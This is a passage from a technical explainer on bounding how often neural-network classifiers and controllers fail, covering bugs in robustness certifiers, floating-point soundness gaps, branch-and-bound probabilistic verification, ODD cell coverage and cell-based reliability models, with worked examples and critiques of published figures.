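She may not need such a low inside error, though. With an outside mass m of 10⁻³, an inside error of 10⁻⁴ gives a bound of about 1.1 × 10⁻³, and establishing that inside error takes about 30,000 labelled inputs. Three million would lower the bound by only 9%. The larger sample is worthwhile only if she can also reduce m to around 10⁻⁶.

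If she can state and prove a property directly, she does not need this sample. In the braking box, for example, the error relative to the stated property is zero if the proof is sound.

### Certificates that are wrong

Errors in verification software occur in practice. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines a published certifier that relies on a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. If the winning score leads by 2 and the lead can shrink by at most 5 per unit of distance, the label cannot change within a distance of 0.4. If the program calculates the constant as 0.05 instead of 5, it will certify the label up to a distance of 40.

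Tobler and colleagues found a bug that produced constants that were much too small when a network had small weights. They trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly labelled and robust to changes of up to 1.58 in Euclidean distance. Tobler and colleagues found changes within that distance that altered the labels of 8,682 of the images reported as robust.

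A second bug made the program certify any input whose scores were all equal as robust at any distance, even though the slightest change could then decide the label. Rounding could also reduce the calculated constant to zero for networks with tiny weights. The researchers wrote a replacement certifier and formally verified its code. An engineer who trains her own network might never trigger these bugs, but one who buys a network from a supplier cannot assume that its weights won't trigger them.

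Rounding can cause errors inside a certified region even when the certifier's code is correct, because deployed networks compute with floating-point numbers. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to find inputs that contradicted verifiers' guarantees. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be sound for a network in exact arithmetic but unsound for the deployed network, where even the order of additions can change the result.

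Murray tested whether this affected the verified certifier from his work with Tobler and Syeda. He found false certificates on three normally trained image classifiers, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. He found none among the test images at the distances normally used to evaluate those models.

He then added a large constant inside each network and subtracted its effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two cancel almost completely, but in floating point they leave large rounding errors. The change lowered the MNIST network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at the usual distance he found false certificates for 24 of the 9,549 test images that the certifier accepted. He found them for 204 images (2.5% of those accepted) in Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) in CIFAR-10. His search could miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

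Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding could move the scores and require a correspondingly larger lead before issuing a certificate. This reduced the share of certified inputs by 0.24 to 6.12 percentage points on five of the six classifiers in the first table. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. Inputs that lose their certificates move outside U, so if the test images were representative of operation, the outside mass for CIFAR-10 would rise from about 54% to 81%. Murray raised the certified share to 32.95% by measuring the rounding errors against a higher-precision run of the same network, and this would lower the outside mass to about 67%.

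## Computing the probability mass when the distribution is known

The engineer also has to calculate the outside mass m, which depends on the input distribution. Suppose for now that she has an exact formula for Q and that Q equals P. She can then find m by integrating Q over the certified regions and subtracting the result from 1. The integral is easy to compute for boxes with independent inputs, harder for other shapes and distributions, and infeasible for whole images.

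### The mass of one box

The *cumulative distribution function* F(t) of an input gives the probability that its value is at most t, so the value falls between a and b with probability F(b) − F(a). If the inputs are independent, the mass of a box with sides from aᵢ to bᵢ is the product of these differences:

[F₁(b₁) − F₁(a₁)] × [F₂(b₂) − F₂(a₂)] × … × [F_d(b_d) − F_d(a_d)].

Suppose the gap follows a normal distribution with mean 40 metres and standard deviation 10, and the closing speed follows an independent one with mean 8 metres per second and standard deviation 2. In the certified box from before, gaps of 20 to 21 metres lie between 2.0 and 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. Closing speeds of 10 to 10.5 metres per second lie between 1.0 and 1.25 above it. The mass of the box is therefore

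(0.02872 − 0.02275) × (0.89435 − 0.84134) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁴.

The box is one of 16,000 equal boxes, so it covers 0.00625% of the area, but it contains 0.032% of the inputs, about five times its share of the area. The masses of all the certified boxes add up to 1 − m.

Normal distributions are unbounded, and these two put about 6 × 10⁻⁵ of the probability on negative gaps or negative closing speeds. None of the engineer's boxes covers those values, so their probability counts towards m. She could not claim a bound of 10⁻⁵ without changing the distribution or certifying more boxes.

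### Correlated inputs, slanted edges and overlaps

Gap and closing speed are unlikely to be independent, because drivers tend to close quickly only when they are far away. With a correlation of 0.6, the mass of the same box falls to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so assuming independence overstated it by a factor of 25. Other boxes would gain mass, but if most of the certified boxes are like this one, the engineer would overstate her coverage and her bound might not hold.

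The mass of a box under correlated normal inputs has no simple formula. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, avoid the problem by writing the inputs in terms of independent ones. Here, if x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the engineer can set

gap = 40 + 10x₁

closing speed = 8 + 1.2x₁ + 1.6x₂,

which gives the right means, standard deviations and correlation. She adds these equations to the network as an extra first layer and verifies boxes in x₁ and x₂, whose masses are simple products again. However, a box in x₁ and x₂ is a slanted parallelogram in gap and closing speed, so she can't reuse her 12,000 proofs and has to run the verifier again.

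Some other kinds of dependence don't need this change. If 70% of driving is in cities and 30% on motorways, and the inputs are independent within each, the mass of a box is 0.7 times its city mass plus 0.3 times its motorway mass.

Regions with flat but slanted sides, or *polytopes*, are harder. If the inputs are normal, the mass beyond a single slanted side still has a formula. For example, the car must brake when the gap is less than 2.2 times the closing speed. With independent inputs, the gap minus 2.2 times the closing speed is itself normal, with mean 22.4 and standard deviation 10.9, so it is negative for 2.0% of inputs. With several sides there is generally no formula, but the engineer can cover the polytope with small boxes. The total mass of the boxes wholly inside is a lower limit on the polytope's mass, and adding the boxes that cross its edges gives an upper limit.

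An ODD can be a polytope in the input space. Boetius and colleagues enclose the polytope in a box and divide the probability that an input is in the polytope and gets an acceptable output by the probability that an input is in the polytope. If the first probability is between 0.45 and 0.46 and the second is between 0.50 and 0.51, the probability of an acceptable output within the ODD is between 0.45/0.51 ≈ 0.88 and 0.46/0.50 = 0.92.

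If the boxes overlap, the engineer has to cut them into non-overlapping boxes before she can add their masses. Extending every edge to form a grid would work, but 1,000 boxes with five inputs could produce 1,999⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁶, cells.

Sampling often takes less computation. A program can draw three million inputs from Q and check whether each falls in any of the boxes, without running the network or knowing any correct answers. If all of them do, m is below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence.

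### Branch and bound

Instead of fixing the regions in advance, the engineer can choose them as she goes, with a method called *branch and bound*. It produces pieces that never overlap, and it concentrates on the parts of the input space with the most probability:

1. Start with the whole input space as one undecided piece.
2. Take the undecided piece with the largest mass and run the verifier on it.
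3. If the network is acceptable throughout the piece, add its mass to the "safe" total. If the network fails throughout, add it to the "unsafe" total.
4. Otherwise, split the piece and return the parts to the undecided list. Repeat from step 2.

At every stage, the safe, unsafe and undecided masses add up to 1. The failure probability p is at least the unsafe mass and at most the unsafe mass plus the undecided mass, so the two bounds differ by the undecided mass.

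The upper limit equals 1 minus the safe mass, which is the earlier bound with U as the safe region and e = 0. Proving that a piece is unsafe doesn't lower this limit, because the bound already counts the whole piece as failures. But it shows that further splitting can't bring the limit below the unsafe mass.

The updated braking network from before, in which b = max(0, g − 1.6v), brakes only when the time to collision is below about 2.07 seconds, so it fails when that time is between 2.07 and 2.2 seconds. With the independent normal inputs, 0.51% of inputs fall in this range, but suppose the engineer doesn't know that.

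She first cuts the input space into four pieces, at a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second. In the piece with larger gaps and lower speeds, 3v − g is at most −10, so a = 0 and the network never brakes. The time to collision there is at least 4 seconds, so not braking is acceptable. This piece contains 42.1% of the inputs, and the other three pieces are still undecided.

The undecided piece with the most mass has gaps below 40 metres and speeds below 10 metres per second. She cuts it at a gap of 24 metres and a speed of 8 metres per second. For gaps of 24 to 40 metres and speeds up to 8 metres per second, a is again 0. The time to collision there is at least 3 seconds, so the car may do either. This piece adds 22.3% to the safe mass.

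Much later, she might reach a tiny piece with gaps from 21 to 21.2 metres and speeds from 9.9 to 10.1 metres per second. The car must brake everywhere in this piece, but a is at most 9.3 and b is at least 4.84, so the score is at most 9.3 − 9.68 = −0.38. The network therefore fails on the whole piece. The totals below leave out the other pieces she would have settled by then.

| Stage | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Limits on p |
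|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Cuts at 40 m and 10 m/s | 0.421 | 0 | 0.579 | 0 to 0.579 |
| Cuts at 24 m and 8 m/s | 0.643 | 0 | 0.357 | 0 to 0.357 |
| Tiny failing piece | 0.643 | 0.00003 | 0.357 | 0.00003 to 0.357 |

With more splitting, both limits would approach 0.0051. She can stop at any point, because the limits are valid at every stage.

Boetius and colleagues process many pieces at once and choose where to cut by quickly estimating which input's range would be most useful to halve. They prove that the bounds converge to the true probability under mild conditions, including that the algorithm keeps cutting along every input. Their best-performing rule for choosing cuts does not guarantee this, but a similar rule that regularly cuts the longest side does. They leave handling rounding errors in the probability calculations to later work.

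### Results on small controllers

Boetius and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks for uncrewed aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units. They bounded how often three of the networks violated a standard safety property when inputs were uniformly distributed. They ran the computation on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

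| Network | Limits after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

The exact rates come from another tool, which took 4.5 to 12.5 hours per network on faster hardware. An hour of branch and bound was enough to show that all three networks violate the property, but it left gaps of 0.21 to 0.63 percentage points, which are hundreds of times larger than 10⁻⁵.

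Cutting pieces in half can be wasteful if the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs lies near one end. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead run the network on sample inputs, keep mostly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit, and fit a regression tree to them. They use the tree to choose cuts that follow the boundary, which leaves larger boxes on either side. A verifier then checks each box, so a poor sample can slow the method but can't make its bounds wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues call these boxes *probabilistic hulls* and align them with the normal distribution of the inputs, much as Boetius and colleagues do with their extra layer.

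On nine ACAS Xu networks, the method left gaps of 0.015 to 0.076 after 47 to 386 seconds with a graphics processor. ProbStar, an earlier tool that tracks sets of inputs through the network, left gaps of 0.046 to 0.120 after 145 to 747 seconds. Li and colleagues stopped splitting once every undecided piece had a mass of 10⁻⁵ or less, so even the smallest gap consisted of at least 1,500 pieces.

They also ran a basic version of branch and bound that always halves the longest side. It did not reach the same stopping point within two hours on any of the nine networks. This is weak evidence of how the two methods compare at their best, because Boetius and colleagues used a better rule for choosing cuts in their own tests. The gaps aren't comparable either, since the networks, input distributions and hardware differed.

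Li and colleagues' other main test used a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units. They stopped at pieces of mass 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁵. The gaps ranged from 0.079 to 0.65 after 13 to 34 seconds, so in the worst case the method had settled only about a third of the probability.

### How the number of pieces grows

A grid with k intervals for each of d inputs has kᵈ cells. Branch and bound needs fewer pieces, because it leaves large pieces whole where the network is clearly safe or unsafe. Most of the work is along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, which has one dimension fewer than the input space and so passes through roughly kᵈ⁻¹ cells. These cells form an undecided layer about 1/k thick. Halving the undecided mass requires doubling k, which multiplies the number of boundary cells by 2ᵈ⁻¹. That factor is 2 with two inputs, 16 with five and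 256 with nine.

The ACAS Xu results are broadly consistent with this estimate. If halving the gap takes 16 times the work, increasing the running time from 10 seconds to an hour should reduce the gap by a factor of about 4.4. The actual factors were 4.4, 16 and 5.4. If those trends continued, reducing the gap to 10⁻⁵ would take about ten years for N4,9 and over 11 million years for N4,3. This is only a rough extrapolation, and the gap would be much easier to reduce if the distribution had little probability near the boundary.

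Boetius and colleagues found a similar limit on networks that predict income from census data. One input has two possible values, four inputs have 38,000 combinations, and eight have 2.4 billion. Their method took less than 30 minutes with up to seven inputs but more than an hour with eight. Network size mattered much less. The time hardly changed for four-input networks with up to 10,000 units, though larger networks had no advantage on this task and may not have learned more complicated boundaries.

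### Splitting at neurons

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split the problem according to the network's internal units instead of its inputs. A unit such as max(0, g − 1.6v) is a linear function once it is known whether g − 1.6v is positive or negative. In the updated braking network, when both units are positive, the score is

s = (3v − g) − 2(g − 1.6v) = 6.2v − 3g.

Splitting on the signs of the two units therefore describes the network exactly with at most four pieces, whereas boxes can only approximate the slanted boundary and must get smaller to approximate it more closely. A larger network may need far more pieces, up to 2ⁿ for n units, but the number of inputs no longer determines how many.

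The disadvantage is that the pieces are polytopes, whose masses are hard to calculate. Wang and Tsiotras estimate each mass from 100,000 random inputs, so their results hold with a stated confidence instead of certainty. In over 99.5% of the problems they solved, that confidence was above 99.99%.

The experiments tested whether a network gave the desired result with probability at least 95%, with a limit of 120 seconds per problem. The table compares how often each approach reached an answer, using the better of the two rules for choosing units.

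| Problem | Inputs | Solved by splitting inputs | Solved by splitting at neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearizenn benchmark | 4 | 100% | 95.0% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| SafeNLP benchmark | 30 | 41.5% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, six hidden layers of 256 units | 784 | 23.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, four hidden layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 0% | 33.3% |

Splitting at neurons does much better on images, but the input distribution was random noise around one image at a time. For MNIST, 99.7% of the noisy images were within a distance of 0.02 of the original. Such a result covers a tiny part of what a camera sees in operation. The 95% threshold is also far from what the engineer needs, and 100,000 samples cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁶ from zero.

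Boxes would be impractical for a whole camera domain even if every pixel were independent. If a box contained 99% of the probability mass for each pixel, it would contain only 0.99⁷⁸⁴, or about 0.04%, of the mass for 784-pixel images. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, it would contain a fraction of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, boxes. Real pixels are also strongly dependent, so the product formula would give the wrong masses.

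### Counting cells

Aviation regulators also ask for evidence about the whole ODD, and one way to provide it is to count cells. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects test data to cover the complete ODD of a machine-learning system. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turn this into a calculation for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divide its five inputs as follows:

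| Input | Range | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine options | 9 |

This gives 55,296,000 cells. The other aircraft always flew level in their scenarios, so they reduced its vertical speed to one interval. They did the same for the previous advice, which doesn't affect the positions of the aircraft, and this left 192,000 cells.

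They then removed cells where a collision was not realistic. At 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can change altitude by about 533 feet in 10 seconds. They counted a vertical distance under 100 feet as a near collision, so they could ignore aircraft more than 633 feet apart vertically with 10 seconds to go. They also removed cells in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

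A cell counted as covered if at least one recorded state fell in it. The 1.97 million records from earlier simulations covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.62%). Those simulations were not designed for coverage. The method mainly produces a list of uncovered cells to turn into new tests.

Both percentages are shares of cells, not probabilities. All 1.97 million records fell in 3.36% of the larger set of cells, so if the simulations had matched real flights, those cells would have held nearly all the probability. The percentage also depends on how the engineer draws the grid. With the original 55,296,000 cells, the same records would have covered at most about 0.1%. Stefani and colleagues note that giving all cells equal weight can direct effort towards improbable conditions, and that one test in a cell does not show that the system behaves correctly there.

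Boetius and colleagues calculated violation rates for ACAS Xu using a uniform distribution, so the rates are shares of volume. They would be failure probabilities in flight only if every combination of inputs were equally likely.

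## A cell-by-cell reliability model

Zhao and colleagues built a model that estimates how likely the next input is to fall in each small cell of the input space and how often the network fails there. Counting covered cells leaves out both quantities. The model applies the earlier partition sum to these cells. It has no separate term for inputs outside U, because every cell gets an estimated error rate whether or not anyone has proved anything about it. Dong and colleagues extended the model to larger problems.

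### Weights, error rates and labels

The failure probability p is the sum of wᵢeᵢ over all cells, where wᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i and eᵢ is the error rate there. Every input in a cell should have the same true label, so Zhao and colleagues make the cells smaller than r, the separation distance between true classes.

The model estimates the cell weights by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each recorded input and adds up the bumps. A cell's weight is the density at its centre multiplied by its volume. The recorded inputs don't need labels for this step.

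To estimate a cell's error rate, they draw random inputs from the cell, run the network on them, and count the outputs that differ from the cell's label. Where that label comes from depends on the type of cell:

- A *normal* cell contains recorded inputs that all have the same label, which becomes the label of the cell.
- An *empty* cell contains no recorded inputs. The network classifies random points from the cell, and its majority answer becomes the label.
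- A *cross-boundary* cell contains recorded inputs with different labels. The model sets its error rate to 1.

The rule for empty cells can hide errors. Suppose the camera network classifies every image in a cell as "green", although all of them show red lights. The cell's estimated error rate is 1 if it contains a correctly labelled recording, but 0 if it is empty, because the vote then makes "green" the correct label. With two classes, an empty cell's estimated error rate cannot exceed one half. Zhao and colleagues justify the vote by assuming that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label inputs there, but that requires finding those regions first.

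In empty cells, then, the model measures whether the output is stable, not whether it is right. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a later overview by one of the model's creators, groups the whole model with measures of "total statistical robustness", defined as the average probability that a small random change to an input leaves the output the same. The classifier that answers "dog" to every image would get a perfect score on that definition. The 2021 model would detect its errors, but only in cells with labelled data.

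Proofs can replace the random sampling. If a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout 80% of a cell, and inputs are spread evenly within the cell, the error rate is at most the unproved share, 0.2. Both papers print the proved share instead, which would give 0.8. This must be a mistake, since a fully proved cell would get an error rate of 1. It can also make a network look safer than it is, because a cell that is only 10% proved would get an error rate of 0.1 instead of 0.9.

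### From cells to an upper bound

The weights and error rates are estimates, each with a mean E and a variance V. Zhao and colleagues combine them as follows, with each sum running over all cells:

E[p] = Σ E[wᵢ] E[eᵢ]

V[p] = Σ ( E[eᵢ]² V[wᵢ] + E[wᵢ]² V[eᵢ] + V[wᵢ] V[eᵢ] )

upper bound = E[p] + z √V[p],

where z is 1.96 for 97.5% confidence. They get V[eᵢ] from the spread of the sampled outcomes, and V[wᵢ] by refitting the density to many random resamples of the data.

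Suppose there are 100 cells, each with a weight of 0.01 (standard deviation 0.001) and an error rate of 0.02 (standard deviation 0.005). Each cell contributes 0.0002 to the mean and about 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ to the variance. For all 100 cells, the mean is 0.02, the variance is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the standard deviation is 0.00054. The upper bound is therefore 0.02 + 1.96 × 0.00054 ≈ 0.021.

The calculation rests on six assumptions:

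- Every input has a surrounding region of radius r in which the true label stays the same, and the data are sufficient to estimate r.
- All inputs in a cell smaller than r therefore have the same true label.
- The data are a random sample from operation.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
- The estimates of all the weights and error rates are independent of one another.

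Zhao and colleagues say that independence is hard to justify in practice and that they assume it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. The assumption allows errors in different cells to cancel out. If the 100 error rates in the example were all too low or all too high together, their uncertainty alone would give a standard deviation of 0.005, and the upper bound would be about 0.030 instead of 0.021. In an overview four years later, Zhao still described it as a challenge to carry such uncertainties through to a claim about a whole system.

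### The two-dimensional example

The square of 250 × 250 cells mentioned earlier comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. The task is to train a classifier on labelled points in the square and find an upper bound on the probability that it mislabels the next point. The square has sides of length 1 and the estimate of r was 0.004013, so Zhao and colleagues gave the cells sides of 0.004. Estimating the error rates took about 42 minutes, at 0.04 seconds per cell. They repeated the exercise on two synthetic datasets.

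| | Siemens data | Sparse synthetic data | Dense synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 62,500 | 62,500 | 250,000 |
| Test error | 0.0180 | 0.0800 | 0.0079 |
| Unweighted cell error | 0.002982 | 0.008025 | 0.004739 |
| Weighted estimate, E[p] | 0.004891 | 0.008290 | 0.005249 |
| Printed variance, V[p] | 0.000004 | 0.000014 | 0.000002 |
| Printed 97.5% bound | 0.004899 | 0.008319 | 0.005252 |
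| Bound from the formula and the printed variance | 0.0088 | 0.0156 | 0.0080 |

The last two rows disagree. For the Siemens data, the printed bound equals 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004, but the formula multiplies 1.96 by 0.002, the square root of the variance, which gives a bound of about 0.0088. The synthetic datasets show the same pattern, allowing for rounding. Either the figures printed as variances are really standard deviations and the printed bounds are correct, or they are variances and the calculation left out the square root, making the printed bounds too low.

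The variance is probably mislabelled. Zhao and colleagues used Gaussian bumps with a width of 0.2, so no cell can have an estimated weight above about 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. With weights that small, the formula can produce a variance of 4 × 10⁻⁶ only if the standard deviations of the weights are typically more than three times the weights themselves, which is implausible for such a smooth density.

Even if the printed bound follows from the formula, it is too close to the estimate. Each bump is 50 cells wide, so the weights of neighbouring cells tend to be too high or too low together. The classifier's errors are concentrated near the middle of the square, so the weights of the cells where they occur share these deviations. The independence assumption ignores this correlation, which makes the standard deviation too small.

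On the Siemens data, both versions of the bound are also well below the test error of 0.0180. If the data are a random sample from operation, as the model assumes, the test error is an estimate of p. With 1,000 test points, for example, a test error of 0.0180 would mean 18 mistakes. A classifier with p = 0.0049 would make about five on average, and 18 or more only a few times in a million.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the low cell errors as a sign that the classifier is robust. The rule for empty cells could also explain them, since it hides any empty cell that the classifier gets entirely wrong. Many cells are likely to be empty, because even one recording per cell would require 62,500 recordings. The test error also exceeds the estimate by the largest factor where the data are sparsest. It is almost ten times the estimate on the sparse synthetic data, 3.7 times on the Siemens data and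 1.5 times on the dense synthetic data. Hidden errors would produce this pattern, but three datasets are too few to confirm that they did.

### Image classifiers

Dividing every pixel's range into intervals would produce far too many cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each image to a short list of numbers, eight for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and divided the space of these lists into cells. They evaluated only the most probable cells: 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. In each cell, they sampled many points and measured how often the classifier failed under random pixel changes around the corresponding images. Each cell took 0.43 seconds for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10, for totals of about 20 and 43 hours of computing.

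| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.0235 | 0.0853 |
| Unweighted cell error | 0.1066 | 0.2381 |
| Weighted estimate | 0.0365 | 0.2344 |

Here the estimates are higher than the test errors, the reverse of the two-dimensional results. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' lack of robustness. The model assumes that inputs are spread evenly around each sample, so it counts mistakes on randomly altered images as though a camera would produce them. In practice, similar photographs differ mostly in lighting, angle or movement, and rarely by random noise in every pixel. If the test images are representative of operation, the CIFAR-10 classifier fails on about 8.5% of inputs, and the 23% estimate applies to a much noisier camera.

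These image results are estimates without a variance or an upper bound. A bound would also have to account for the unevaluated cells. Zhao and colleagues suggest evaluating enough cells to cover, say, 99% of the probability, then assigning the remaining cells either an error rate of 1 or an average based on the evaluated cells.

Suppose the network never fails in the evaluated cells, which hold 0.99 of the input probability. Setting the failure probability of the unevaluated cells to 1 gives 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. This is an upper bound, with the unevaluated cells as the outside mass, and a better network cannot lower it. Assigning those cells the average failure probability of the evaluated cells instead gives 0, but this is only an estimate, and it assumes that rare inputs are no harder than common ones.

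### Balls around recorded images

Dong and colleagues replaced the cells with balls around images. They compress the recorded images and fit a density to the results. They then turn each compressed image back into a full-size one and surround it with a ball of pixel changes, with a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Finally, they choose k balls at random, estimate the error rate in each, and calculate a weighted average and its variance:

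E[p] = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

V[p] = ( Σ wᵢeᵢ² / Σ wᵢ − E[p]² ) / (k − 1).

This variance reflects only the random choice of balls. Dong and colleagues assume that the uncertainty in the individual weights and error rates is negligible in comparison.

Dividing by the sum of the weights treats the chosen balls as if they held all the probability, so the average ignores inputs that fall between balls. In the bound p ≤ m + (1 − m)e, the average estimates e and leaves out m. If the balls held 60% of the inputs and had an average error rate of 0.001, the formula would give 0.001, but the bound would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.001 ≈ 0.4. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that building the balls from existing data can introduce bias and recommend checking the set of balls and rebuilding it if necessary.

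The formula also counts the input distribution twice. The balls surround recorded images, which are already more numerous where inputs are common, and the weights are also larger there. These weights would be appropriate if the balls were drawn evenly from the whole input space.

For example, suppose 90% of inputs are of a common type with an error rate of 0.001, and 10% are of a rare type with an error rate of 0.1. The true failure probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109. A random sample of recordings would contain the two types in the right proportions, so its plain average would be about right. If both types occupy the same volume, however, the density is nine times as high for the common type, and the formula gives

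(0.9 × 9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.0022,

a fifth of the true value.

Dong and colleagues tested two classifiers on each dataset, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes.

| Classifier | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0235 | 0.000474 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.000177 |
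| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

The estimate for the ordinary MNIST classifier is 50 times lower than its test error and 77 times lower than the 0.0365 that Zhao and colleagues reported for a classifier with the same training and test errors. Dong and colleagues note that the MNIST weights are very uneven, and the double counting would exaggerate the effect of this unevenness. The sample may also make the classifier look more reliable than it is. It contains 70,000 balls, as many as there are images in MNIST, and 60,000 of those images are training images, on which the classifier's error rate was only 0.0051.

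On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the estimate by more than two thirds but nearly doubled the test error, so the two measures rank the two classifiers in opposite order. The estimate would be the better guide for choosing between them only if random pixel changes realistically represented what the camera captures.

*Adaptive multilevel splitting*, a sampling method for rare events, estimates the error rate inside each ball. It draws random inputs from the ball, keeps the 10% that come closest to causing a mistake, generates new inputs that come at least as close, and repeats until some of them cause mistakes. Each round lowers the estimated probability by a factor of ten, so reaching 10⁻⁶ takes about six rounds, while ordinary random sampling would need millions of inputs.

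For one MNIST ball, the method estimated an error rate of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹, but even an estimate that small doesn't prove robustness. Dong and colleagues ran the verifier AI2 on one ball for each of the four classifiers, and it proved none of them robust. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier failed on an estimated 42% of its ball, so there was no robustness to prove. The other three had estimated error rates below 10⁻¹⁸, so they may have been robust but too difficult for AI2 to verify. All four balls would fall outside U in the engineer's bound. Dong and colleagues did not run AI2 on the full samples because it would have taken too much computation.

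Dong and colleagues also applied the model to object detectors for a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle. Because successive video frames are not independent, they define an input in their safety argument as the frame in which an object first appears. Adversarial training improved the reliability estimate for the underwater vehicle. On the ground vehicle, it reduced average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and they warn that such a loss of accuracy can outweigh any gain in robustness.

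A smaller test used a decision tree with 11 inputs that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients. The reliability model's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples. This supports the sampling method but cannot show that the assumed input distribution is right.

### Learned robot controllers

A robot's controller makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects the inputs that follow. Dong, Zhao and colleagues therefore apply the model to whole runs in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (2022). Each cell is a small set of starting states, and its weight is the probability that a run starts there. The model estimates the probability that a run from a random start leads to a crash or other hazard.

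For each cell, a verifier calculates a set that contains every path the robot could take from any starting state in the cell. If this set doesn't overlap the unsafe area, every run from the cell is safe. This method is closer to the engineer's bound than the image experiments are, because it uses a proof instead of random sampling inside the cell.

The main difficulty is that the calculated set grows at every step. Simple ranges grow especially fast because they don't record how quantities are related. If x lies between −1 and 1, for example, range arithmetic places x − x between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. The verifier POLAR instead represents each quantity by a *Taylor model*, a polynomial plus an error interval. In x − x, the polynomials cancel and only the error intervals widen the result.

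The robot researchers added a shortcut for network units of the form max(0, x). If x is negative throughout the set, the output is exactly 0. If x is positive throughout, the output is x and the verifier introduces no new error. The verifier needs an approximation only if x can have either sign. According to the paper's revised version, the shortcut made the verifier about 19 times faster and its sets tighter.

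The experiments used a BlueROV2 underwater vehicle trained to dock in a cage. In the first version of the paper, Dong and colleagues report that the original POLAR's sets became so loose after 50 steps that they covered both safe and unsafe areas. Besides improving the verifier, they added a dead zone of ±0.1 around the target to stop small errors from accumulating near it.

They then sampled 500 starting states in a real water tank and compared the verified reliability estimate with one from testing single starting points. The verified estimate was lower, as expected, because a cell passes only if the verifier can show that all its paths are safe. The controller was also not very reliable. The researchers attribute this to its training, which took no account of safety, so it learned to head straight for the dock as fast as it could.

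Verifying every possible starting state required more computing power than was available, so the result is an estimate from a sample. Random starts could also provide a bound. If the verifier had proved all 500 cells safe, the zero-failure bound would have limited the probability of a start without a proof to about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. That figure would hold for the real vehicle only if the verifier's equations of motion were accurate, and only for starts distributed like those in the tank.

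## Where the input distribution comes from

Any estimate Q of the input distribution describes only the traffic, vehicles and drivers that produced the data. The engineer therefore has to know what her data are a sample of before she fits a density or counts anything.

### What each source samples

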